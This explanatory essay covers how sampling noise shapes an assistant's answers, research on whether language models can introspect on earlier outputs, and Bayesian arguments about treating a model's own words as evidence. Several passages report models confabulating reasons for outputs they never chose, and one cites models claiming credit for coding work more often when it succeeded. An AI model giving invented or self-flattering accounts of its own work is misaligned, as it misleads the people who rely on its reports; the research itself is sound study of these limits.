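Suppose a slightly different phrasing of the question lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 0.5. A probability of 99% falls to about 98%, which nobody would notice, but a probability of 60% falls to about 48%. With random sampling, "yes" then becomes somewhat less common, but if the software always takes the more likely answer, every "yes" turns into a "no". Near an even split, always taking the most likely word therefore makes the answer more sensitive to phrasing than random sampling does. In the guessing games, Luo and colleagues set the temperature to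 zero for every model that allowed it, and the named targets still changed from turn to turn, because the text added each turn changed which target was most likely.

Taking the likeliest word at each step may not even produce the likeliest answer. Suppose the affirmative replies about Python begin with "Yes", "It" or "Version", each with a probability of 20%, while the negative replies all begin with "No", at 40%. The affirmative answer is more probable, at 60%, but the assistant would start with "No" and tell every engineer that the library does not support 3.9.

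Asking the model for a probability may work better. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, a single reply stating a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power they could get from all the other responses together. If the engineer had asked how likely the library was to run on 3.9, and the assistant had answered "about 60%", she would have learned from that one sample most of what the flat statement left out. However, they tested this on diagnoses, games and forecasts, not on facts about software. The stated probability also depends on the reasoning the model happens to sample first, so she would still do well to ask more than once.

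## Whether a model can tell why it said something

Suppose the installation on the old server fails, and the engineer asks her assistant why it said the library supports Python 3.9. It will almost certainly give an explanation, perhaps that it relied on a compatibility table or that it confused two versions of the library. Either would sound reasonable, but whether she should believe it depends on what information the model can still access about its earlier answer.

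A common view is that a model has no privileged memory of its reasons. This view combines three claims:

1. The model has no record of why this draw came out as it did.
2. The model has no access to what it was inclined to say before the draw.
3. The model has no access to the computation behind that inclination.

The first claim holds by construction, because nobody stores the random numbers behind the draws.

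The second and third claims are empirical. In the engineer's case, the inclination is the 60–40 split between the two answers, and the computation is whatever in the network produced that split. A model might be able to recover the split without being able to identify what produced it. The cached activations from earlier turns remain available when the model writes a new reply, so information about the split could in principle reach its explanation. Researchers have tried to find out whether it does.

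### Rereading and introspecting

An assistant can most easily explain an earlier answer by rereading the conversation and working out a likely reason. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this counts as introspection.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a lenient definition of introspection. A model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped to cause the report. Even this definition excludes many self-reports. When they asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it wrote it, the model described brainstorming, picturing the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times, though it had no means of reading anything aloud. They conclude that the model was most likely imitating how human writers talk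 about their work.

Their example of genuine introspection concerns sampling temperature. They asked an older model, Gemini Pro 1.0, to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and judged the temperature to be low. At a high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes and quivering scents and judged the temperature to be high. The temperature affected the judgement through the sentence, so the two were causally linked, as the definition requires.

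Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this makes introspection too easy. Suppose an experimenter takes a feverish man's temperature while he sleeps and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and says that he has a fever, his report is accurate and his fever helped to cause it, but he has not introspected. Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

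They also repeated the temperature test with four newer GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. A model was also no better at judging its own temperature than other models were when given the same prompt and sentence.

The two definitions differ on whether an assistant that only rereads its transcript is introspecting. Suppose the engineer's assistant can still see its earlier reasoning, finds a mention of the compatibility table there, and cites it. This could be introspection under the undemanding definition, because the reasoning led both to the answer and to the later report. Comșa and Shanahan do have a reservation about reports that refer back to earlier turns. Any model could receive another model's conversation and carry on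 as if it had written it, so they kept their own tests within a single reply. For Song and colleagues, this reservation is enough to rule out introspection, because a second model with the same text could give the same report just as well.

The stricter definition of introspection is more useful here. It requires the assistant to report an internal state by accessing that state, not by reading the transcript. If the assistant can only reread the transcript, the engineer could just as well show it to another model. The assistant's own account of its earlier answer adds information only if it can introspect in this stricter sense.

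### A word that the model did not choose

The best-known test of whether a model can tell what it was earlier inclined to say is in Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used *inserted text*, words that someone else places in the model's turn (also called a prefill). He showed a Claude model a sentence, such as one about an old clock ticking on a wall, and asked what word it thought of as it read. Instead of letting the model answer, he inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. Then he asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident.

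The models usually said that it was an accident, which is correct. But a model could give that answer without remembering anything, by rereading the conversation and noticing that bread has little to do with clocks.

Lindsey therefore changed the model's activations while leaving the text alone. He recorded the model's activations when it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for 100 other words. The difference served as an internal representation of bread. He then added this representation to the model's activations while it read the sentence about the clock, before the inserted reply. The model then more often said that it had meant to say "bread", and it invented a reason why bread had come to mind. In one of Lindsey's two printed examples, the model gives its invented reason confidently, while in the other it recognizes that its explanation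 is bizarre and backs away from it.

Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, planting the word's representation at several strengths and in many layers of the network. Another Claude model judged whether each response disowned the word. The two most important controls did not produce the same effect. In one, he planted the representation of a different random word, so a mere disturbance in the network can't explain the result. In the other, he planted the right representation after the inserted reply, while the model read the follow-up question. He also checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the planted representation had overwritten it.

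A model that relied only on the text in front of it would have given the same answer with or without the planted representation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models have some access to their earlier inclinations. It is less clear that the model retrieved a stored intention. Planting "bread" may instead have changed how it interpreted the sentence, so that bread seemed a natural response to a ticking clock. Lindsey describes a range of possibilities, from the model working out again what it would have said to retrieving a prediction it made at the time.

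He also stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable and usually fail. In a separate experiment, he told the models that he might plant a thought and asked whether they noticed one. Even at the best strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the planted concept in only about 20% of trials. In the test with inserted words, he compared the models using the layer and strength that worked best for each. That can show that the effect exists, but not how large a part it plays in ordinary conversation. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect, but several newer generations of Claude have been released since.

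The access to earlier states that Lindsey found also led the model to a false conclusion. The model said it had chosen "bread" when it had not, because its earlier activations were consistent with choosing that word. So evidence that a model consults its earlier states does not show that it reports them correctly.

### Reading its own words

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that models recognize their own text even when nobody asks them about it. They measured the uncertainty of a model's next-token distribution by its entropy,

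H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. If the Python answer came down to a single token, a 60–40 split would have an entropy of about 0.67, and a 99–1 split an entropy of about 0.06.

Five assistant models answered the same 20 questions, and each model then read all the answers. Each was less uncertain about the next token when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. Overall, G. and Lindsey estimate that a model is between a quarter and a third as uncertain on its own text as on other text. The gap was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and largest for those with about 70 billion. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap before it was trained as an assistant, even on the same texts.

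Part of the explanation lies in surprise. The surprise of a token is S = −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave it beforehand. After each new token, the entropy changed roughly according to

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

where a and β are constants fitted to the data. Take the 60–40 split again. Drawing the likelier token gives a surprise of 0.51, which is below the entropy of 0.67, and drawing the other gives 0.92, which is above it. With the same β, the model would be somewhat more certain about its next words after the likelier token than after the other one. When G. and Lindsey altered the network's internal representation of surprise, its uncertainty changed accordingly. A trace of how likely the last draw was therefore does survive for a while and affects what the model writes next, although this is a long way from being able to report it.

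They also found that assistant models largely settle on a topic before writing the first word. For each of eight requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", Llama-3.1-70B chose from fewer topics in 50 fresh attempts than it did before its training as an assistant. But the model may just favour one food, as GPT-4o favoured one number in the guessing games, rather than choose a food in each conversation before it starts writing.

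G. and Lindsey tested this more directly. They told Llama-3.1-70B there was a 50% chance that someone had written the beginning of its answer, then asked it to answer a question and judge whether this had happened. For each of five subjects, they made a general request, such as to think of a food, and inserted a specific opening, such as "Haggis is". The model estimated the probability that text had been inserted at 0.56 to 0.99.

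They then replaced the cached activations for the user's request with those from a different request, "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting", leaving the visible conversation unchanged. The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the five subjects, and to 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements. In the reverse test, where the model had freely chosen its own food, replacing the cached request with the one about haggis could make it conclude that somebody else had written its opening. This happened in all eight subjects they tried, though only at some of the points in the answer where they made the swap.

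G. and Lindsey interpret this as the model comparing its answer with an intention it stored while reading the request. The swap still worked when they made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict, which suggests that the model makes the comparison only when it needs to. The comparison also does not seem to depend on surprise. Swapping only the part that affected the network's representations of surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, while swapping the rest reproduced the whole effect.

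However, the swap may have changed more than an intention. The cached activations for "Describe haggis" also record what the user asked for, so the model may have been checking whether its answer fitted the request. An answer about pizza would look suspicious after a request for haggis, whatever the model had planned to write. But such a check cannot fully explain the results, because "Haggis is" fits a request to think of a food, and the model still flagged it before any swap. The model could somehow tell that it was unlikely to write this opening, but it is hard to say whether it used a stored plan, its general preferences or the style of the opening.

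G. and Lindsey ran some of the experiments, including the swaps, only on Llama-3.1-70B, and all the models they compared were well behind the best available. Their requests were also simple, so they do not know how a model would do in a long coding session, where its own words alternate with files, search results and the output of other programs.

### Noticing that something is odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that access to internal states is not enough for introspection. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold would detect alterations reliably without representing anything about itself. In their view, introspection also requires the model to represent its own states as such, for example by registering that its answer was a guess.

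Singh and colleagues extended Lindsey's experiment with planted thoughts. To the trials with and without a planted concept, they added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these concepts as planted thoughts. Even when the models had the option of attributing the thought to the prompt, they couldn't distinguish planted concepts from those in the prompt. Relatedly, Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models can detect that something unusual has happened without being able to identify the planted concept.

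This objection has less force against the experiment with "bread". Planting a representation of the wrong word in that experiment did not have the same effect as planting one of the right word, so a general sense that something is odd would not explain the result. A reliable alarm would also be useful to the engineer even if it fell short of introspection, because she needs to know how far to trust the assistant when it says that it did or didn't mean something.

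The evidence on that point is discouraging, because what a model reports depends heavily on how it is asked. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the concept and asked the model whether one had been planted. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%, barely above the 0.2% when they had planted nothing. After they added a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9%, against 0.8% with nothing planted. The signal was strong in the later layers of the network and faded just before the output. But the same document made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate.

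Training as an assistant may also teach models to deny that they notice anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B detected planted concepts in 10.8% of trials, and in 63.8% after researchers disabled the part of its activations associated with refusing requests. False alarms also rose, from zero to 7.3%. So when an assistant says it can't know why it gave an answer, it may be repeating something it learned to say, and the engineer has little more reason to trust this than a confident explanation.

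The general question remains open. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that leading models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond in a given situation. But *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) still describes privileged access as debated.

### Reasons and ownership

Even a model that knew what it had been about to say might not know why. The evidence is mixed. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations. He also cites an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their choices. But Singh and colleagues point out that the models may have been reporting something stored during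 training, rather than observing a decision as they made it. Similarly, a woman who knows that she generally cares more about price than colour doesn't necessarily know why she bought a particular coat.

The engineer wants to know why her assistant gave a particular answer. If it says that it relied on a compatibility table, it may be describing what happened, or it may be constructing a reason that fits the words in the transcript, as Claude did for "bread". The two kinds of explanation can look identical. People are not obviously better at explaining themselves. Singh and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson for the finding that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour. A person's invented reason can be as sincere and fluent as a correct one.

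A model's claim that it wrote something is also less informative than it sounds. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 recognized inserted text that went against its preferences in only 9–35% of cases, though with no false positives. They also found that some models were more likely to claim coding work as their own when it had succeeded than when it had failed.

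Recognizing inserted text would not help much with an unlucky draw anyway. Suppose "bread" had a probability of one in 100,000 as a response to the sentence about the clock. Its surprise would be about 11.5, compared with 0.92 for an answer that had a 40% chance. A model that compares its words with what it was inclined to say could easily reject "bread", but it would have good reason to accept either answer about Python as its own, because it was quite likely to give either one. If the engineer asked whether "3.9" had been an accident, an honest and perfectly accurate assistant could only tell her that "3.9" had been somewhat more likely than the alternative.

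The assistant can still defend its claim. When the engineer challenges the statement about Python, the assistant owes her reasons to think that the library supports 3.9, but these need not be what led the model to say so. It can read the release notes now and cite them. But if it says "I said it because I had checked the release notes," it makes a further claim about the past, which is false if it never checked them. The engineer can test the reasons against the documentation, but she can test the claim about the past only if the conversation or a log of the assistant's actions shows what it read.

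## Whether an earlier answer is evidence that it is right

An hour after telling the engineer that the library supports Python 3.9, the assistant starts to write the installation script for the old server. It could read the release notes first, or it could rely on its earlier answer. If it relies on that answer, it might treat it as evidence about the library, as it would a remark from one of her colleagues, and become more confident that 3.9 will work. Or it might treat the matter as settled and write the script without considering how likely the answer is to be true.

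People use their own past words both as evidence and as decisions. A woman who finds a gate code in her own handwriting on an old envelope treats the note as evidence, since she presumably copied the code from somewhere. When she finds "Tuesday: swim" in her diary, she goes because she decided to when she wrote it, even though the entry is no evidence about whether Tuesday is a good day for swimming.

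The philosopher Richard Moran, in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), makes a related distinction between two kinds of question about one's own mind. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering an intention she already had, and a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding. Questions about belief can be deliberative too. Someone who wonders what she thinks about her chances of arriving on time normally looks at the clock and the traffic rather than at herself. If she could learn what she believed only from psychological evidence, she would know her own mind the way she knows a stranger's.

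The engineer asked about the library, and the assistant can answer her properly only by considering reasons to think that Python 3.9 will or won't work. Having just read its earlier answer, the assistant is also in a good position to predict that it will give the same answer again, but she didn't ask for that prediction. Josep Corbi (2007) objects that Moran separates the two attitudes too sharply, and that much of what Moran describes as an interplay between them takes place within deliberation itself. On that view, a person might weigh her earlier opinion along with everything else as she makes up her mind. The assistant could do the same with its earlier answer, but it would need to know how much weight the answer deserves.

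### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to show how a model can give its own choices too much weight. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show which box he opened and what was in it, but not what he knew beforehand.

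Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize, so P(θ = 1) = 1/2. Because the expert always picks correctly, P(a = 1 | θ = 1) = 1 and P(a = 1 | θ = 2) = 0. When the model watches him open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The model is right to be certain, because the expert would have opened the other box if the prize had been there.

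Now the model replaces the expert, without any information about where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 and picks one at random. If it then applies the same formula to its own pick, it gets P(prize | pick) = 1 whichever box it picked, although that box will contain a frog half the time.

The formula fails because the expert's pick depended on where the prize was, while the model's depended only on a random number. The remedy is to treat the model's pick as an *intervention*, which means setting a variable by one's own act, so that its value says nothing about its usual causes. The notation for this is do(a). In place of P(a | θ), the calculation uses a probability Q(a) that is the same wherever the prize is, and which therefore cancels:

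P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (Q(1) × 1/2) / (Q(1) × 1/2 + Q(1) × 1/2) = 1/2

The probability of finding the prize is then 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2, as it should be.

However, what the model finds in the box is evidence of where the prize is. If it opens box 1 and there is a frog inside, the prize must be in box 2. Ortega and colleagues conclude that one learns from the effects of one's actions, not from the actions themselves.

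This result depends on what causes what. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the choice of box determined where the prize was, choosing box 1 would be a good reason to expect the prize there. Similarly, the assistant can be certain that the table is named "orders" because it created the table and chose that name. But whether the library supported Python 3.9 was settled long before the engineer asked, and the assistant's answer could not change it.

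### Learners that copy themselves

A model can keep making the same mistake despite a great deal of contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model imitates the expert without knowing which arm is best. In one run, arm 1 was best, but the model that treated its own pulls as evidence of which arm was best tried arm 3, then arm 4, and then pulled arm 3 eighteen times in a row, and only five of its 20 pulls paid out.

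A short calculation shows why losing did not put it off. Suppose the model pulls an arm once and gets nothing. At the start, it gave that arm a probability of 20% of being the best. If it counts the pull as if the expert had made it, the new probability is

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

The model is now more confident in an arm that has just failed. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out, and the probability falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or about 8%. In the printed runs, the models that treated pulls as interventions tried more arms and came to favour the best one.

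In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) varied how often the expert made mistakes and how often the feedback was wrong. At some settings, a learner that treated its own past pulls as the expert's eventually did as well as the expert. At others, it chose an arm at random and was still pulling it after 2,000 rounds. A small change in either setting could change which of these happened. They note that engineers had long seen something similar in self-driving cars, which sometimes kept repeating their last steering or braking action.

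*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of human drivers who slow down when the forecast warns of ice, even if they cannot see any on the road. A car that learned from them but has no forecast may conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice. According to the paper, ordinary conditioning, which counts the learner's own actions as evidence, still leads to nearly the right beliefs if most of the evidence about the hidden fact comes from the effects of actions. It goes badly wrong if most of the evidence comes from the expert's choices. The mistake disappears if the learner can see everything the expert saw, because the choice of action then reveals nothing more.

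In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether further training removes the false confidence. They trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and five varied, and only the experts knew the full code. The model learned to predict that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches, because it always opened for the experts. After more training on its own games, including the failures, the gap between its predictions and the true chances fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on a standard measure of divergence. It still opened the lock only about one time in six, roughly as often as before, because it had no information about the last part of the code.

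Companies use similar training to turn a text predictor into an assistant, so current assistants may make the mistake less often than the theory alone suggests. Ortega and colleagues propose a different kind of training, in which the model acts and an expert shows it what he would have done in the resulting situations. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends this line of work to experts who know only part of the hidden information.

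### The same mistake in conversation

Ortega and colleagues apply their argument to language models. The people who wrote the training text knew things that the text doesn't mention, so what they wrote is often evidence of what they knew. When a model generates a similar sentence, no such knowledge lies behind it. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess is now part of the text the model is continuing, and texts in its training data that named an author were usually right, so the model may go on to treat the guess as a fact.

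*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) suggests that a single sentence can strongly affect a model that is still undecided. Researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a move on a grid and added a sentence claiming that, on a second look, its second-ranked move was the correct one. The analysis covers 201 cases in which the model had gone on to choose a different move. Where the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, it switched to the suggested move every time. Where the probability was 95% or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to the sentence's meaning, based on comparisons with a neutral sentence and one that supported the model's top-ranked move. No second look had taken place, so the model was relying on a report of an observation that nobody had made. Giving the report some weight may still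 have been reasonable, because a sincere report of a second look would deserve some.

A model would have to recognize its own words before it could discount them. G. and Lindsey found that assistant models do recognize their own words to some extent, but that these models were more certain of the next word in their own text. In a chat, the uncertainty of Llama-3.1-70B tended to fall even when the word it had just read was exactly as surprising as its predictions implied. This may not be the mistake that Ortega and colleagues describe, because a model that has started a sentence about haggis has good reason to be more certain of its next word without any new belief about haggis.

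A common test of whether a model updates its beliefs rationally would not reveal the mistake either. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) use this test, which checks the *martingale property*, in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*. If a Bayesian reasoner simulates what will happen next from its own predictions, its probabilities afterwards must on average equal those it started with. The overconfident model with the two boxes passes, because half its picks make it certain of box 1 and the other half make it certain of box 2, which averages out to 1/2. Chen and colleagues found that the models they had trained on slot-machine problems failed even this test, although they chose almost as well as a Bayesian method. They also cite a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues that found the same failure in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other language models.

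### What the Python answer adds

Suppose the assistant's credence that the library supports Python 3.9 is 0.6 before it answers. Suppose also that people who write about compatibility have usually checked. They write that a library supports 3.9 in 95% of cases where it does and in 5% of cases where it doesn't. If the assistant reads its own sentence as if one of these people had written it, its credence becomes

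(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.97

If it treats the sentence as an intervention, its credence stays at 0.6.

The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a test installation fails 10% of the time if the library supports 3.9 and 80% of the time if it doesn't. After a failed test, the assistant that started from 0.6 drops to about 16% and looks for a reason its original answer might be wrong, such as an outdated table. The one that started from 0.97 is still 78% confident, so it will probably blame the server. Only experiments can show how much real assistants' confidence rises when they see their own answers.

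The assistant may still decide to treat the question as settled, for instance because checking would take more time than a failed installation would waste. That can be sensible, but it does not change the probability that the installation will fail.

One might object that the answer must be worth something as evidence, since it came from a model that learned about the library in training. For the engineer, it is. Imagine that on half of such questions the assistant has a 90% probability of saying "yes", on the other half it has a 10% probability, and in each case that is also the probability that "yes" is correct. A single "yes" should raise her confidence from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, because it suggests which kind of question she has asked. But if the assistant knows that its probability of saying "yes" is 90%, it should be 90% confident whichever answer it happened to draw.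 With q as that probability,

P(supports | answer, q) = P(supports | q)

because once q is fixed, only the random number decides the answer, and the random number has nothing to do with the library.

Models have at best unreliable access to their own earlier inclinations, so a real assistant may be partly in the engineer's position. It could then learn a little from its earlier answer about what it tends to say, and through that about the library. But it must not count the same knowledge twice. It might consider the question again, arrive at 60%, and then add its earlier answer as a second opinion that is right 60% of the time. That would give 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. The extra nine points are unjustified because both figures come from the same training.

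### An answer that records work

Some earlier answers deserve more trust than anything the assistant could produce on the spot. Suppose the engineer asks which of two versions of a database driver is compatible with all forty packages in her project. The assistant checks the packages one by one and names the older version. Later, during another task, the first answer it produces is that she needs the newer one.

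Assume that the long calculation is right 90% of the time and a quick guess 60% of the time, whichever version is correct, and that their errors are independent. The two can disagree in two ways. Either the calculation is right and the guess is wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, or the calculation is wrong and the guess is right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Given that they disagree, the calculation is right with probability

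0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) = 6/7 ≈ 86%

The assistant should therefore keep to the older version, or redo the calculation if a mistake would be expensive.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, because the same model produced both answers and a false belief about one of the packages could affect both. But the conclusion hardly depends on this assumption. Let x be the probability that the calculation is wrong and the guess is right, which is at most 0.1 because the calculation is wrong only 10% of the time. The probability that the calculation is right and the guess is wrong is then 0.3 + x, so when the two disagree, the calculation is right with probability (0.3 + x) / (0.3 + 2x). This falls from 100% when x is zero to 80% when x is 0.1, so the calculation is at least 80% likely to be right however the errors are related.

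The assistant's earlier answer is evidence in a way that the model's choice between the two boxes was not, even though the assistant also sampled every step of its calculation. The model had no more information when it picked a box than it did afterwards. The assistant used information about forty packages to reach its answer, and a quick guess an hour later ignores most of it. The earlier answer is useful because it saves the assistant from repeating the calculation, and it would add nothing if the assistant could repeat the whole calculation instantly.

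The earlier answer's advantage depends on knowing that it came from a long calculation. If the conversation contains only the name of a version, and half of such answers come from long calculations and half from guesses, the earlier answer is right in only two out of three disagreements.

### Forgotten evidence

People often believe something without remembering how they came to believe it. A man may be sure that a museum closes on Mondays and have no idea how he learned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* uses the term "the problem of forgotten evidence" for the puzzle of why such beliefs can still be justified.

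In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman argued that people rarely keep track of their grounds, and would fill their minds with clutter if they tried. He concluded that a person may go on believing something until she has positive reason to think her grounds were no good. Tyler Burge started from the fact that reasoning takes time. Someone at the tenth step of a proof is no longer thinking about the evidence for the second, yet the conclusion depends on that evidence. In Burge's view, memory keeps the earlier steps justified while she works on the later ones.

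Frise (2016), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, criticizes the principle that a belief that was justified when formed and is retained in memory stays justified unless there is some reason against it. He names both men as supporters of this principle. A transcript satisfies some of the principle's conditions better than others.

A transcript retains what was said better than human memory does. It keeps the exact words unless someone edits or deletes them, whereas the prevailing view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people partly reconstruct the events they remember. But the principle is about beliefs, and a transcript keeps only words, preserving a guess as faithfully as a considered judgement. Burge's account fits best within a single stretch of reasoning, where the earlier steps are still in the context and the model wrote each one as something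 to build on. It fits less well when only one sentence from an hour ago remains.

The principle also requires the belief to have been justified in the first place. The philosopher Jackson, quoted in the encyclopedia, summarizes this view of memory as "garbage in, garbage out". The answer about the database driver was plausibly justified, but the flat statement about Python was not. With a credence of 0.6, the assistant was entitled to say "probably", and storing its answer accurately cannot make a "yes" justified.

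Harman's rule is more permissive, since it lets someone keep a belief until they have reason to doubt its grounds. An assistant that could tell how evenly its answer had been split would have such a reason. But suppose the assistant noted in its hidden reasoning that the compatibility table was two years old, and the service then discarded that reasoning. The assistant has now lost its reason for doubt, so Harman's rule seems to permit a confidence that it ruled out before. Some philosophers, including Matthew McGrath and Richard Feldman, accept this result because they think someone with no remaining reason to doubt a belief has no reason to give it up. The engineer would find this hard to accept, because deleting the warning did not update the table.

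Thomas Kelly describes two people who finish a long piece of reasoning in exactly the same state of mind, although one of them made a serious error along the way. He finds it plausible that only the other is fully justified. Similarly, two of the engineer's conversations could contain the same sentence about Python, produced after a careful check in one and by a guess in the other. Even if Kelly is right that the two sentences differ in justification, a model that receives identical text in both conversations has no basis for relying on one more than the other. It would have a basis if the first conversation also contained the output of a test installation on Python 3.9, but then it could rely on that output without needing to trust its earlier sentence.

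## What happens to sampling noise when the first answer binds

Suppose the engineer's project depends on Python 3.9 in ten places, including the installation script, the test settings and the user manual. For each one, the assistant has to decide whether the library will run on that version. It could reconsider the question each time or rely on the answer it first gave her. If it relies on its first answer, one random draw fixes all ten decisions, which is the main reason to worry that holding a model to its first answer amplifies sampling noise.

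"Amplifies" could mean that the assistant makes more errors on average. It could also mean that the ten decisions tend to be all correct or all wrong, or that the assistant becomes more confident in its answer than its evidence warrants. A rule can have any one of these effects without the others.

### One draw or ten

Assume for now that the library supports Python 3.9, so that a fresh draw has a 60% chance of being right. An assistant that draws afresh for each decision gets six of the ten right on average. An assistant that keeps its first answer has a 60% chance of getting all ten right and a 40% chance of getting none right, which also averages six. Keeping the first answer therefore does not make the assistant less accurate on average.

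It does make the errors move together. Count a decision as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that a single decision has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If every pair of decisions has a correlation of ρ, then for n decisions

variance of the share that is right = 0.24 × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

With fresh draws, ρ is 0 and the share of right answers over ten decisions has a variance of 0.024. If the assistant keeps its first answer, ρ is 1 and the variance is 0.24, ten times as large. The standard deviations are about 15 percentage points with fresh draws and 49 with a kept answer. The gap widens as the project grows. Over a hundred decisions, the variance would fall to 0.0024 with fresh draws but stay at 0.24 with a kept answer.

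Across many users, keeping the first answer leaves the total number of errors the same but concentrates them on fewer people. If 10,000 engineers asked the question and every assistant kept its first answer, about 4,000 engineers would get ten wrong decisions each and the rest would get none. With fresh draws, nearly every engineer would get a few wrong decisions. Fresh draws may be no improvement if the decisions have to fit together, since an installation script for one version of Python is little use with test settings for another. The chance that all ten decisions are right is 60% if the assistant keeps its first answer, but 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, if it draws each time.

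### Voting before deciding

Keeping the first draw may still be worse than some other way of choosing an answer to keep. For instance, the assistant could draw five answers, each in a separate conversation so that none influences another, and adopt the most common one. The chance that at least three of the five are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%

With eleven draws it is about 75%. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues popularized this kind of majority voting for reasoning problems in 2022 under the name "self-consistency". An assistant that votes and then keeps the winner is as bound by its answer as one that keeps its first draw. It gains eight points with five draws because it takes more draws before committing.

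These figures assume that the more common answer is right. If the library does not support 3.9, each draw has only a 40% chance of being right, and voting lowers that to 32% with five draws and 25% with eleven. The assistant cannot tell whether the more common answer is right. Suppose its credence of 0.6 is accurate, so that the more common answer is right on 60% of such questions. A single draw is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. A vote of five is right about 54% of the time and a vote of eleven about 55%, and adding more draws cannot raise this above 60%.

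Voting removes sampling noise but gives the assistant no new information about the library, so it has to read the release notes to do better than 60%. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* makes a similar point about sending a model the same question several times to see whether its answers agree. Agreement measures the model's confidence, and a model can be confidently wrong.

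### The urn

Each answer could make the same answer somewhat more likely next time, which is a middle case between ignoring an earlier answer and always repeating it. A standard model for this in probability theory is Pólya's urn. The urn starts with six balls marked "right" and four marked "wrong". Someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with one more ball of the same kind.

If the first ball is right, the chance that the next one is right rises to 7/11, or about 64%. If the first ball is wrong, that chance falls to 6/11, or about 55%. The average over both cases is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6, the same as on the first draw. The average stays at 0.6 for every later draw, so the urn is no less accurate on average than fresh draws.

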